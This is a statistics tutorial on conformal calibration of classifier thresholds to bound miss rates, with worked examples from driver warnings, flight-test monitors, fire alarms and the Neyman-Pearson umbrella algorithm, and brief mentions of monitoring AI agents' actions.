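# Conformal calibration of classifier thresholds to control missed unsafe cases

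## What a guaranteed miss rate means

Conformal calibration is a family of statistical methods for setting an automated checker's cut-off so that the share of unsafe cases it misses has a stated upper limit. The checker can be almost anything that outputs a number, such as a camera model that rates how drowsy a driver looks, a filter that rates emails for phishing, or a monitor that rates each action an AI agent is about to take. The methods require no knowledge of the checker's inner workings and no model of how the data arise, and their bounds hold at any sample size. They do require labelled examples kept out of the checker's training, and an assumption about how those examples relate to later cases.

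### The checker and its two errors

A checker is a fixed model that gives each input or action a suspicion score. The user picks a threshold, t, and the checker flags every case that scores t or above and passes the rest.

A checker scores ten actions, four of them unsafe. The unsafe actions score 0.35, 0.62, 0.80 and 0.91, and the safe ones score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.70. At t = 0.60, the checker misses the unsafe action at 0.35, so its miss rate on this sample is one in four, or 25%. It also flags the safe action at 0.70, so its false-alarm rate is one in six, or about 17%. Lowering t to 0.35 removes the miss, but the safe action at 0.55 is now flagged too, which doubles the false-alarm rate to about 33%. The prevalence, meaning the share of all cases that are unsafe, is 40% here. It doesn't affect either error rate, because the miss rate is calculated only from unsafe cases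 and the false-alarm rate only from safe ones.

Those percentages describe ten actions, but a user wants to limit the miss rate among all future unsafe cases, P(score below t given unsafe), which many sources call the false-negative rate. The target miss rate, α, is the highest value the user will accept. In most of what follows, α is 5%.

### Why 5% on a sample is not 5% later

Raising the threshold until the checker misses exactly five of 100 scored unsafe examples does not guarantee a 5% miss rate on new unsafe cases, for two reasons.

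One reason the miss rate on a sample can differ from the true rate is sampling error, which occurs even if the user fixed the threshold in advance. A threshold with a true miss rate of 8% will miss five or fewer out of 100 unsafe cases about 18% of the time. A 5% miss rate on a sample of that size is therefore fairly weak evidence that the true rate is 5%.

The later miss rate also tends to exceed 5% because the user did not fix the threshold in advance, but raised it as far as possible while keeping the sample's misses to five. If no two scores tie, the scores of the 100 unsafe examples divide the scale into 101 gaps, and the next unsafe case is equally likely to land in any of them. A threshold at the sixth-lowest score has six gaps below it, so the later miss rate, averaged over repetitions of the whole exercise, is 6/101, or 5.9%. With only 20 unsafe examples and one permitted miss, still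 5% of the sample, the average is 2/21, or 9.5%. The average is always higher than the sample's miss rate, and the difference is largest when unsafe examples are scarce.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the naive procedure as using a noisy estimate of the error rate in place of the true rate. They correct for this by aiming for an error rate slightly below α on the sample. For α = 5%, this allows four misses among 100 unsafe examples instead of five, and none among 20. Split conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from the rank order of held-out scores, already includes this correction.

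### Exchangeable data

The argument about gaps assumed that the next unsafe case is equally likely to land in any of them. This holds when the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) illustrates this with tiles in a bag. One person writes each observed value on a tile, puts the tiles in a bag, shakes it and hands it to a second person, who can read the values but doesn't know their original order. The data are exchangeable if, given those values, every order is equally likely.

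A more familiar assumption is that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), with each case a separate draw from one fixed distribution. All i.i.d. data are exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be independent. Shafer and Vovk illustrate this with two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it twice. The tosses are exchangeable because heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads each have probability 0.09. They are not independent, because a first head raises the chance of a second from 50% to 82%.

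The requests a checker sees are i.i.d. if they are sampled independently from a stable stream of traffic. If a laboratory shuffles 500 recorded incidents, calibrates on 300 and tests on the other 200, its data are exchangeable but not i.i.d., because each draw removes an incident from the pool. If a company calibrates on phishing emails from spring and deploys in autumn, after the senders have learned to reword their messages, its data are neither i.i.d. nor exchangeable. The autumn emails score lower as a group, so swapping a spring email with an autumn one changes the joint distribution, and the gap argument no longer applies.

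Only an unsafe case can be a miss, so the condition has to hold among unsafe cases alone. That is why calibration to limit misses uses only those cases (a class-conditional guarantee) rather than all cases pooled.

### Average and high-confidence guarantees

M(t) is the true miss rate at threshold t, and t̂ is the threshold that calibration produces. Since t̂ depends on which examples happen to be in the calibration set, M(t̂) does too. A user can ask for either of two bounds on M(t̂).

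The average guarantee is

E[M(t̂)] ≤ α,

where the expectation runs over possible calibration sets. Put differently, the chance that a new unsafe case scores below t̂ is at most α, provided that both the calibration set and the new case count as random. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, prove a bound of this type for graded losses as well as for plain misses.

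The high-confidence guarantee is

P(M(t̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability runs over calibration sets only. Here δ is the calibration failure probability, the allowed chance of drawing a set that yields a threshold with a true miss rate above α. This is the form of guarantee in Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, who suggest 10% as a representative δ.

The practical difference is large. For i.i.d. scores without ties, M(t̂) follows a Beta distribution (a standard family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1), and which one depends only on the number of calibration cases and the number of misses allowed. Neither the checker nor the data matter. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, credit the result to Vladimir Vovk. With 100 unsafe calibration cases and a 5% target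 it gives these figures:

| Misses allowed among the 100 | Average later miss rate | Chance that the deployed threshold misses more than 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.9% | 62% |
| 4 | 4.95% | 44% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 4% |

Allowing four misses among the 100 satisfies the average guarantee but leaves a 44% chance that the resulting threshold will exceed the 5% limit for as long as it is used. Bounding the average may still be right for an operator who recalibrates often on fresh data, or who runs many separately calibrated sites and cares about the total. For an operator who calibrates once and keeps the threshold for years, the high-confidence form is more relevant because it bounds the chance that a single calibration produces a threshold that exceeds the limit. With δ at 10%, it allows only one miss, because two would leave a failure chance of about 12%. Allowing fewer misses requires a lower threshold,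 which causes more false alarms.

With more calibration data, the deployed miss rate tends to be closer to the target. Its standard deviation is roughly the square root of α(1 − α)/(n + 2), where α is the target miss rate and n is the number of unsafe calibration cases. At a 5% target, that is 2.2 percentage points for n = 100 and 0.7 for n = 1,000. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration points as a rule of thumb. At a 10% target error rate, the true rate then typically falls between 8% and 12%. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) works in the other direction, using the Beta distribution to find the calibration set size needed for a chosen confidence level.

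The stronger guarantee also requires a stronger assumption. Angelopoulos and colleagues note in their textbook that exchangeability is enough for the average guarantee, but the high-confidence one needs the quantiles of the calibration scores to concentrate near their true values. I.i.d. sampling ensures this, but exchangeability alone does not. *Learn then Bet* (2026), a paper on when to intervene in the behaviour of AI agents, makes the same point.

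### Three rates that are easy to confuse

A bound on the miss rate applies only to the share of unsafe cases that a checker passes. Suppose a checker with a 5% miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate handles 10,000 cases, of which 1% are unsafe. It flags 95 of the 100 unsafe cases and passes the other 5. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 safe cases and passes the other 8,910.

| Rate | Calculation | Value |
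|---|---|---|
| P(passed given unsafe), the miss rate | 5 / 100 | 5% |
| P(unsafe and passed) | 5 / 10,000 | 0.05% |
| P(unsafe given passed) | 5 / 8,915 | 0.056% |

The last two figures look far more reassuring than the first, mostly because unsafe cases are rare. If the operator switches the checker off and passes everything, both rise only to 1%, while the miss rate rises to 100%. In this setting, a supplier who promises that at most 1% of passed cases will be unsafe could therefore keep that promise without a checker.

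The rates also respond differently to a change in prevalence. If prevalence rises to 10% and the checker's two error rates stay the same, P(unsafe and passed) rises to 0.5% and P(unsafe given passed) to about 0.61%. The miss rate is still 5%, though the number of missed cases has risen from 5 to 50. The miss rate is not the only rate worth bounding, since people who have to act on the cases that get through may care most about P(unsafe given passed). But users can't convert a bound on one rate into a bound on another unless they know the prevalence and sometimes also the false-alarm rate.

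The checker flags 1,085 cases, of which 95 are unsafe, so reviewers examine more than ten safe cases for every unsafe one.

### What calibration cannot provide

Calibration sets a threshold on the checker's scores but cannot improve how those scores rank cases. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this with scores that are pure noise, where the guarantee still holds but the output is useless. If a checker's scores are unrelated to danger, catching 95% of unsafe cases requires flagging about 95% of all cases. A block-all threshold, so low that the checker flags every case, meets any miss-rate bound. A stated miss rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate.

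The bound also does not apply to each input separately. A fixed checker with a fixed threshold always gives the same input the same result, so an unsafe prompt that scores 0.2 against a threshold of 0.3 gets through every time. The 5% is an average over unsafe cases, and all the misses may fall on one type of attack. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove in the textbook that, where inputs vary continuously and no exact input ever recurs, any method that bounds the miss rate at each input for every possible data distribution does no better than one that ignores the data. Such a checker would have to flag every input, including harmless ones, with probability at least 95%. In *Conformal Prediction*, a survey of the field, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) also describe a guarantee for each input as impossible and list the weaker substitutes that researchers pursue, such as guarantees within classes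 or groups.

Shafer and Vovk trace this limit to the idea of confidence that the statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1937. The 95% is a property of the procedure. Before seeing any data, a person could safely offer 19 to 1 odds that the procedure will be right about the next case. After seeing the calibration examples and the new input, the same person might have good reason to withdraw the offer.

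"Calibration" has a second, nearly independent meaning in machine learning. A model is calibrated in this sense when its scores match observed frequencies, so about 20% of the cases it scores at 20% turn out to be unsafe. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that a model can be perfectly calibrated in this way by giving every case the same score, equal to the prevalence. If 1% of cases are unsafe, a checker that always outputs 0.01 is calibrated but cannot distinguish unsafe cases from safe ones. Threshold calibration uses only the order of the scores, which need not be probabilities. If the same strictly increasing rescaling is applied to old and new cases, the recalibrated threshold flags the same cases as before.

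### Origins

The high-confidence guarantee is the older of the two. In the early 1940s the statistician Samuel Wilks studied tolerance regions, which are sets built from a sample to contain a chosen fraction of the population. Statisticians of that period built them using the Beta distribution of ranked observations. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed conformal prediction between 1996 and 1999. Its scores derive from attempts by Andrey Kolmogorov, Vovk's former teacher, to say when an item in a finite sequence looks out of place. The original method required refitting the model for each candidate answer. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman introduced the split version, which fits the model once and sets a threshold on held-out data. Work on risk control followed from 2021, when Stephen Bates and four co-authors extended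 high-confidence bounds to losses other than simple misses, provided the loss never rises as the output becomes more cautious. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos and colleagues removed that restriction by treating each candidate setting as a hypothesis to test. *Conformal Risk Control*, also by Angelopoulos and colleagues, extended the average guarantee to graded losses.

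## Driver and robot warning systems set from a few dozen unsafe cases

The simplest way to bound a miss rate is to apply split conformal prediction to unsafe cases alone. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* for a system that warns drivers and another that warns when a robot is about to fumble an object. Recordings of dangerous situations are expensive to collect, but they found that about 30 were enough to guarantee a 5% miss rate without the system warning all the time. The guarantee holds only on average, which matters a good deal with so few cases.

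### Scoring danger in advance

A driver warning has to come before the danger, so the system uses a simulator, meaning any model that predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes. For driving, Luo and colleagues used Trajectron++, an existing model that predicts the paths of nearby road users. They call a situation unsafe if the distance to another road user actually falls below a set limit. Their distance measure treats a car straight ahead as closer than one the same distance away to the side.

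The system applies the same measure to the predicted paths to get the surrogate safety score, which stands in for the true future distance. A short predicted distance means danger, so the suspicion score is the surrogate score with its sign reversed. For the robot, the surrogate score is a neural network's estimate of the probability that a grasp will succeed, and an unsafe case is a failed grasp.

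Calibration needs past situations with a recorded prediction and outcome, and it uses only the unsafe ones. A poor simulator causes more false alarms but does not affect the bound on misses.

### The rule and its proof

Sort the suspicion scores of the n unsafe calibration cases from lowest to highest and call them s(1), s(2), …, s(n). The rule is

t = s(k), where k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋,

and the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. If no scores tie, k − 1 of the calibration cases lie below the threshold, which gives the four permitted misses for 100 cases at a 5% target.

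The proof puts the earlier argument about gaps in general form. Suppose that no two scores tie, and rank the new score together with the n old ones, from lowest to highest. Exchangeability makes all n + 1 ranks equally likely for the new case. The checker misses it exactly when its score is below s(k). That happens when fewer than k calibration scores lie below it, or in other words when its rank is k or lower. Since k of the n + 1 possible ranks qualify,

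P(miss) = k/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The inequality holds because k is α(n + 1) rounded down. Ties cannot raise the miss rate above k/(n + 1), because if the user breaks them at random, the ranks stay equally likely and every missed case still has rank k or lower. Ties may push the rate below k/(n + 1), because the checker also flags any case that scores exactly t.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proves more generally that calibrating within any category of cases bounds the error rate within that category. Luo and colleagues round up where the rule above rounds down, then compensate by aiming 1/(n + 1) below the target. The two versions give the same threshold unless α(n + 1) is a whole number, in which case theirs allows one fewer miss.

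### The smallest usable calibration set

The rule needs k to be at least 1, so α(n + 1) must be at least 1. The minimum number of unsafe cases is therefore

n = 1/α − 1,

which is 19 for a 5% target and 9 for a 10% target. With 18 cases and a 5% target, k is zero. Even the lowest calibration score is then too high a threshold, and only a block-all threshold meets the bound. Stricter targets need more cases, a serious problem in DNA-synthesis screening, where few known hazards exist. Luo and colleagues need strictly more than 1/α − 1 cases because of their rounding. In practice they suggest about 1.5/α − 1, or roughly 30 at a 5% target, to keep false alarms low.

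With fewer unsafe cases than the minimum, randomising can meet the target only by adding false alarms. With nine unsafe cases, an operator could toss a coin for each new situation, flag it automatically on heads, and on tails compare its score with the lowest of the nine. The average miss rate would be half of 10%, which meets the 5% target, but at least half of all safe situations would set off an alarm. Luo and colleagues prove that any method that meets the target using only the order of the scores must have a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − α(n + 1), which is 50% here. They conjecture that the same limit applies to every method.

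### Why 30 cases give both 3.2% and 9.5%

With 30 unsafe cases and a 5% target, α(n + 1) is 1.55, so k is 1 and the threshold is the lowest of the 30 scores. The average miss rate is at most 1/31, or 3.2%.

Suppose a checker whose threshold was fixed beforehand catches all 30 of 30 new unsafe cases. A checker with true miss rate p does this with probability (1 − p)^30, which drops to 5% when p is 9.5%. The usual 95% upper confidence bound is therefore 9.5%, so 30 perfect results are not enough to certify a 5% miss rate. It seems odd that choosing a good threshold takes less evidence than checking one.

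The oddity disappears once the whole distribution of the calibrated threshold's miss rate is in view. For i.i.d. scores without ties, replace each unsafe score by the fraction of all unsafe cases that score below it. These fractions are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The true miss rate at the chosen threshold, M(t̂), is the k-th smallest of them, and the k-th smallest of n uniform numbers has a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. For k = 1 the formula is short, because the smallest of 30 numbers exceeds x only if all 30 do:

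P(M(t̂) > x) = (1 − x)^30.

This is the Beta(1, 30) distribution, and its mean is 1/31, or about 3.2%. Setting x to 5% gives 0.95^30, or about 21%, so roughly one calibration set in five produces a threshold that misses more than 5% of unsafe cases. Setting x to 9.5% gives a probability of about 5%. At 95% confidence, the calibrated threshold therefore has the same 9.5% upper bound on its miss rate as the fixed checker, and the 3.2% is lower only because it is an average.

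*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) notes that even a large dataset can leave this much uncertainty if engineers calibrate separately for each region of an aircraft and some regions have few data points.

The average miss rate also cannot serve as evidence about a fixed checker. Suppose a checker outputs only 1 for "unsafe" or 0 for "safe", and wrongly outputs 0 for 8% of unsafe cases. In about 92% of calibration sets, at least one of the 30 unsafe cases scores 0, so the rule sets the threshold at 0 and the system flags everything. In the other 8% of sets, all 30 cases score 1, the threshold is 1, and the miss rate is 8%. The miss rate averaged over all calibration sets is 0.7%, which is within the guarantee, but only because the system usually flags everything. An engineer who sees the checker catch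 all 30 cases would be wrong to conclude that it misses at most 3.2% of unsafe cases. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, use a similar two-case example to show that even the high-confidence form of conformal prediction does not give a confidence interval for a fixed yes-or-no system. They trace misreadings of this kind to three 2024 papers on the safety of control systems, and recommend ordinary binomial confidence intervals instead.

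Vovk gives an exact condition for the high-confidence guarantee. For scores without ties, the chance of exceeding a 5% miss rate equals the chance of k − 1 or fewer successes in n independent trials that each succeed 5% of the time. For a 5% target this works out as follows:

| Unsafe calibration cases (n) | k | Average miss rate | Chance that the deployed threshold misses more than 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
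| 19 | 1 | 5.0% | 38% |
| 30 | 1 | 3.2% | 21% |
| 38 | 1 | 2.6% | 14% |
| 39 | 2 | 5.0% | 41% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9% | 28% |

Going from 38 to 39 unsafe cases nearly triples the chance of exceeding 5%, because the 39th case lets the rule move up to the second-lowest score. The average guarantee allows this move, which reduces false alarms. An operator who cares more about the chance in the last column can keep using the lowest score, and high-confidence rules, such as those for fire and smoke alarms, do this systematically.

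Luo and colleagues overstate how many more unsafe cases a high-confidence guarantee needs than an average guarantee. They put the requirements on the order of 1/α² and 1/α because they rely on Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound that is loose when error rates are small. With α at 5% and a 10% chance that calibration fails, Hoeffding's inequality requires at least 461 unsafe cases, even if the checker misses none of them. Vovk's exact condition requires 45 when the threshold is set at the lowest score.

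### Results on driving and grasping

Luo and colleagues tested the driver warnings on two public collections of recorded traffic. The nuScenes dataset has 952 scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long, and the Lyft dataset has about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds. Paths within a scene are correlated, so the researchers drew one path at random from each scene. They did not calibrate on scenes used to train Trajectron++. They repeated the experiment 100 times with randomly reshuffled calibration and test sets, and averaged the results.

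The calibration sets contained 50 to 70 unsafe cases for nuScenes and about 50 for Lyft. On both datasets, the average miss rate stayed within the proven bound and within one or two percentage points of the target. The false-alarm rate on nuScenes was well below 1%. However, "unsafe" seems to be a broad label. The nuScenes calibration split has only 105 scenes, so about half or more of its paths counted as unsafe, and most of those are very unlikely to have been near-collisions.

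They also deleted safe examples from the calibration set to simulate data collection that focuses on dangerous situations. The results barely changed, as expected, because the rule uses only the scores of unsafe examples.

Grasping was harder. Luo and colleagues used data from DexNet 4.0, a collection of simulated attempts to pick up synthetic objects, and again averaged over 100 random splits. At a target miss rate of 5%, the system missed 5% of failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of successful ones. Raising the target to 10% doubled the miss rate to 10% but cut the false-alarm rate by nearly two-thirds, to 4%.

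To see how much the surrogate score matters, the researchers then mixed it with random noise, first at a weight of 25% and then at 50%, and finally replaced it with noise altogether. The miss rate stayed within the bound every time, but the false-alarm rate rose with each step, reaching between 90% and 95% with pure noise. At that point the system warned about almost every grasp.

### One driver and a fleet

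Luo and colleagues suggest that the average guarantee suits an individual driver better than a company with many vehicles. A driver may face only one serious situation in several years. If the system was calibrated on 30 unsafe cases, it has at most a 3.2% chance of missing that situation. It doesn't matter to the driver how much of this risk comes from an unlucky calibration set and how much from an unusual situation on the road.

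A fleet operator faces both risks on a larger scale. Suppose its cars meet 1,000 unsafe situations. On average they miss about 32. But all the cars use the same threshold, so adding more cars does not average out the effect of an unlucky calibration set. There is a 21% chance that the expected number of misses is above 50, and a 5% chance that it is above 95.

Misses can also cluster because the situations are related. The average guarantee requires only that each new case, taken singly, is exchangeable with the calibration cases. Several moments from one drive can meet this requirement even though they depend on each other. If glare hides a lorry from the cameras, it will probably still hide it a second later. The average miss rate can therefore be correct even when misses occur in groups. A company notices this grouping, though a single driver usually doesn't.

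Luo and colleagues looked for such clustering in the Lyft data by measuring how much the miss rate varied over the 100 random splits. The variance was 0.0019 at a 4% target and below 0.003 at every target. They take this as evidence that users need not worry much about correlated failures unless the test cases are highly correlated. But a variance of 0.0019 is a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, which is larger than the 4% target. Sampling noise can explain most of it, since independent misses with about 50 unsafe cases for calibration and 50 for testing would give a variance of roughly 0.0015. So the data show no clear sign of clustering, but the experiment was poorly suited to finding any, because drawing one path per scene and shuffling the scenes removes most of the dependence that a fleet would meet on a single foggy morning.

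Someone who drives mostly in rain may face a higher miss rate than the stated average. Luo and colleagues leave guarantees for specific conditions to future work.

### A warning monitor for test pilots

In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) designed a monitor for pilots who fly aggressive manoeuvres to find out how an aircraft behaves. They simulated a manoeuvre in which the pilot applies the rudder one way for a second and then the other way for a second, drawing the aircraft's parameters at random for each flight. A flight became unsafe when its sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g, and the monitor had to raise the alarm at least 0.25 seconds earlier to give the pilot time to react.

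The monitor uses the three latest readings, taken 0.05 seconds apart, to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead. It then compares the prediction with stored examples from safe and unsafe flights. The suspicion score is high when the nearest unsafe example is close and the nearest safe one is far away.

Calibration uses the same 50 unsafe flights that supply the stored examples. Reusing them would normally void the guarantee, because every stored case is at distance zero from itself. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, solve this by scoring each unsafe example against the other 49. A fully symmetric comparison would also allow the new case to be a stored example's nearest neighbour. Leaving the new case out can only make the stored examples look less suspicious, which lowers the threshold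 and leads to more alerts. The average guarantee therefore still holds, and no unsafe flight has to be set aside. The extra alerts make the method somewhat more cautious than the target requires, so with 50 unsafe flights, the average miss rate at the required alert time can be up to about four percentage points below the target. The prediction step does not affect the proof because it was fitted only to safe flights.

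Checking for danger many times per flight doesn't weaken the bound on misses. An unsafe flight counts as missed only if the monitor gives no alert at any check up to the required alert time. Every missed flight therefore has no alert at the last of these checks, so the bound for that check covers the whole flight. On safe flights, repeated checks increase the chance of a false alarm. Agents that can take several separate harmful actions need a different analysis, because an early alert may not catch a later action.

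In the flight-test experiment, the researchers calibrated the monitor on 10 datasets of 50 unsafe flights each and tested it on 500 simulated flights. Its miss rate, averaged over the 10 calibrations, stayed below the target across the range of targets they tried. A simpler monitor, which scored flights by their predicted sideways acceleration, slightly exceeded the target. The researchers attribute this to averaging over only 10 calibrations, which is plausible because, at a 10% target, ordinary split calibration on 50 cases gives miss rates with a standard deviation of about four percentage points. The average of 10 would still have a standard deviation of more than one point.

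The simpler monitor also separated safe flights from unsafe ones better than the nearest-neighbour version. It had the advantage of using the known acceleration limit directly, whereas the nearest-neighbour score is meant for dangers that nobody can write down as a formula. The test conditions favoured both monitors, because the calibration and test flights came from the same simulator with the same range of parameters and were therefore exchangeable by design. With a real aircraft, the bound would depend on whether its parameters resemble another draw from the range the engineers chose.

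Monitors for newer robots usually bound false alarms instead. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang et al., 2026) compares methods for monitoring models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. Six of these methods set their alarm threshold by conformal calibration, and none of the six bounds the miss rate. One likely reason is that a bound on false alarms needs only successful runs, which are easier to collect. The paper's own monitor uses Learn then Test to bound both error rates, counting an alarm only if it comes before the failure. Both targets held in every certified run on familiar tasks. On tasks absent from calibration, where exchangeability no longer holds, even the false-alarm target held in only 40% to 86% of certified runs.

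## Fire and smoke alarms with a stated confidence level

*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) sets the threshold that determines whether a camera-based fire alarm sounds for each image. It uses the same rank rule that Luo and colleagues used for driver warnings, but with far more unsafe examples. This rule still guarantees a limit on the miss rate only on average over calibration sets. An older rule, from 2016, uses the same ranked scores to bound the miss rate of the particular threshold deployed, at a confidence level the operator chooses.

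### From boxes to an alarm

Compact object detectors can run on cheap, low-power devices. They draw boxes around suspected flames or smoke and give each box a confidence between 0 and 1. Sandireddy tested two public detectors, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s, on the 4,306 test images of the public D-Fire dataset. An image is unsafe if its labels include at least one fire or smoke box. The alarm misses an unsafe image if the image's overall score is below the threshold. A misplaced box doesn't count as a miss as long as the alarm sounds.

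The simplest suspicion score for an image is the highest confidence among its boxes. Sandireddy compared this with a "noisy-OR" score, which combines the top three boxes so that weak evidence adds up. For example, two boxes at 0.4 give 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. Another variant ignored any box that covered less than 0.1% of the image, assuming that tiny boxes are usually noise.

Sandireddy split the images randomly into two halves 200 times, each time using the unsafe images in one half to set the threshold and measuring the miss and false-alarm rates on the other half. The average miss rate was at or just below the target for both detectors and all three scores, at targets of 10%, 5% and 1%. False-alarm rates at the 5% target were between 1.2% and 3.0%. Without calibration, a common fixed threshold of 0.5 on the most confident box missed 17.3% of unsafe images with YOLOv8n and 8.4% with YOLOv5s.

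At the 1% target, false alarms rose to between 6.7% and 21.9%. The detectors drew no box on some unsafe images, such as one with a tiny fire on the horizon, so these images scored zero. If more than 1% of unsafe images score zero, only a threshold that blocks every image can meet the target. Ignoring small boxes made this worse, because a distant fire may produce only small boxes.

Even the lower false-alarm rates would be a nuisance on a live camera. At the 5% target, YOLOv8n's rate using the most confident box was 2.3%, or about 33 false alarms a day for a camera that checks one image a minute. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary footage, since many of D-Fire's safe images show fog, clouds and other scenes that resemble fire or smoke.

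The 5% also covers all types of fire together, and miss rates differ between them. With the same score and target, the two detectors missed 8.2% and 8.6% of images that showed only smoke, but under 1% of those that showed both fire and smoke. Faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so the alarm is least reliable at the stage when a warning would help most.

The detection rate had a standard deviation of about one percentage point across the random splits, roughly as expected with 1,000 unsafe images in each half. With 1,000 unsafe calibration images and a 5% target, the chance that the deployed threshold misses more than 5% of unsafe cases is about 48%. Most of those thresholds would miss only slightly more than 5%, but an installer could not promise a buyer that a particular alarm misses at most 5%. Sandireddy leaves such guarantees to future work and points to the Neyman–Pearson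 umbrella algorithm.

### The umbrella algorithm

Tong, Feng and Li designed the algorithm for problems in which one kind of error is much worse than the other (*Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, 2016). Its name comes from the Neyman–Pearson approach to hypothesis testing, which limits the worse error and then minimizes the other. It is called an "umbrella" algorithm because it works with any checker that outputs a score.

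They use "class 0" for the class that matters most and "type I error" for the chance of misclassifying one of its members. In their cancer example, class 0 is the patients who have cancer, so the type I error is the miss rate and the type II error is the false-alarm rate. Many other fields use the two error terms the opposite way round. The original scores are also high for harmless cases, so the version below reverses them.

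Sort the n unsafe calibration scores from s(1), the lowest, to s(n), as for the driver warnings. Each score is a candidate threshold. Suppose that no scores tie, and let q be the score below which exactly a fraction α of all unsafe cases lie. The candidate s(k) has a true miss rate above α exactly when it is higher than q, which happens when at most k − 1 of the n calibration scores lie below q. Each calibration score lies below q with probability α, independently of the others, so the number that do is binomial. The probability that candidate s(k) breaks the target is therefore

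V(k) = Σ C(n, j) α^j (1 − α)^(n − j), summed over j = 0, 1, …, k − 1,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. V(k) rises with k, because a higher threshold is less strict. The algorithm takes the largest k for which V(k) is at most δ. Ties can only make the true probability smaller than V(k).

This is the binomial condition that Vovk gave for split conformal prediction, applied in reverse. The user fixes the confidence level and solves for the rank. Searching through n candidates needs no correction for multiple tests because V(k) depends only on n, α and k, so the user can choose k before seeing any scores. Picking the best of several scoring formulas on the same images does need a correction, and phishing filters provide an example of how to make it.

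### The minimum number of unsafe examples

The strictest candidate is the lowest score, s(1). It breaks the target only if all n calibration scores lie above q, which has probability (1 − α)^n. If even that exceeds δ, no candidate will do. The minimum is therefore

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

At α = δ = 5% this is 58.4, so the algorithm needs 59 unsafe examples. The average guarantee needs only 19.

| Target miss rate (α) | Average guarantee | High confidence, δ = 10% | High confidence, δ = 5% | High confidence, δ = 1% |
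|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 19 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 | 299 | 459 |

(Tong and colleagues print the 29 and the 45 the wrong way round in their discussion.)

At a 5% target, adding 40 examples to the 19 required by the average guarantee cuts the chance of deploying a threshold that misses too many unsafe cases from 38% to just under 5%. Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra examples, since the minimum grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Going from δ = 10% to δ = 1% at the same target takes 45 more. A stricter target takes many more examples, because the minimum is roughly proportional to 1/α.

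Even 59 calibration cases can be too many to collect when the unsafe class is rare. Tong and colleagues applied their method to forecasts of state-led mass killings, where only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded the start of an episode. Holding out half of those 60 leaves 30 for calibration, and the lowest miss-rate target they can support with δ at 10% is 7.4%. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lung cancer dataset with only 31 patients in the priority class, about half the number needed at α = δ = 5% even if none go to training. The paper removes the minimum sample size by assuming that the measurements in each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same spread. The guarantee then depends on that assumption, and a few dozen cases give little evidence about the shape of the distribution's tail, where the threshold has to go.

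### An example with 200 unsafe images

An installer has 200 independent unsafe images and wants to be 95% confident that the deployed alarm misses at most 5%. With n = 200 and α = 5%, the formula gives these values:

| Threshold | Misses among the 200 | Average later miss rate | Chance that the deployed threshold misses more than 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| s(1) | 0 | 0.5% | 0.004% |
| s(4) | 3 | 2.0% | 0.9% |
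| s(5) | 4 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| s(6) | 5 | 3.0% | 6.2% |
| s(10) | 9 | 5.0% | 45% |

The installer should use s(5), the fifth-lowest score, which has a failure chance of 2.6%. The failure chance for s(6) is 6.2%, above the 5% limit, and no rank lies between the two. The average guarantee would allow s(10). The higher confidence requires a lower threshold, which misses about half as many fires on average as the target permits but causes more false alarms. With eight more images, s(6) would be acceptable.

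### How often the naive threshold fails

Tong and colleagues tested the obvious alternative of picking the least strict threshold with a sample error of at most 5%. They simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each, with about half the cases in the priority class. The scores came from two overlapping Gaussian distributions, so they could calculate each threshold's true error exactly. Only about half of the 1,000 thresholds had a true error below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the error over five parts of the data, did no better. When they chose the threshold from an error curve measured on a separate test set, about 30% of thresholds still had a true error above 5%.

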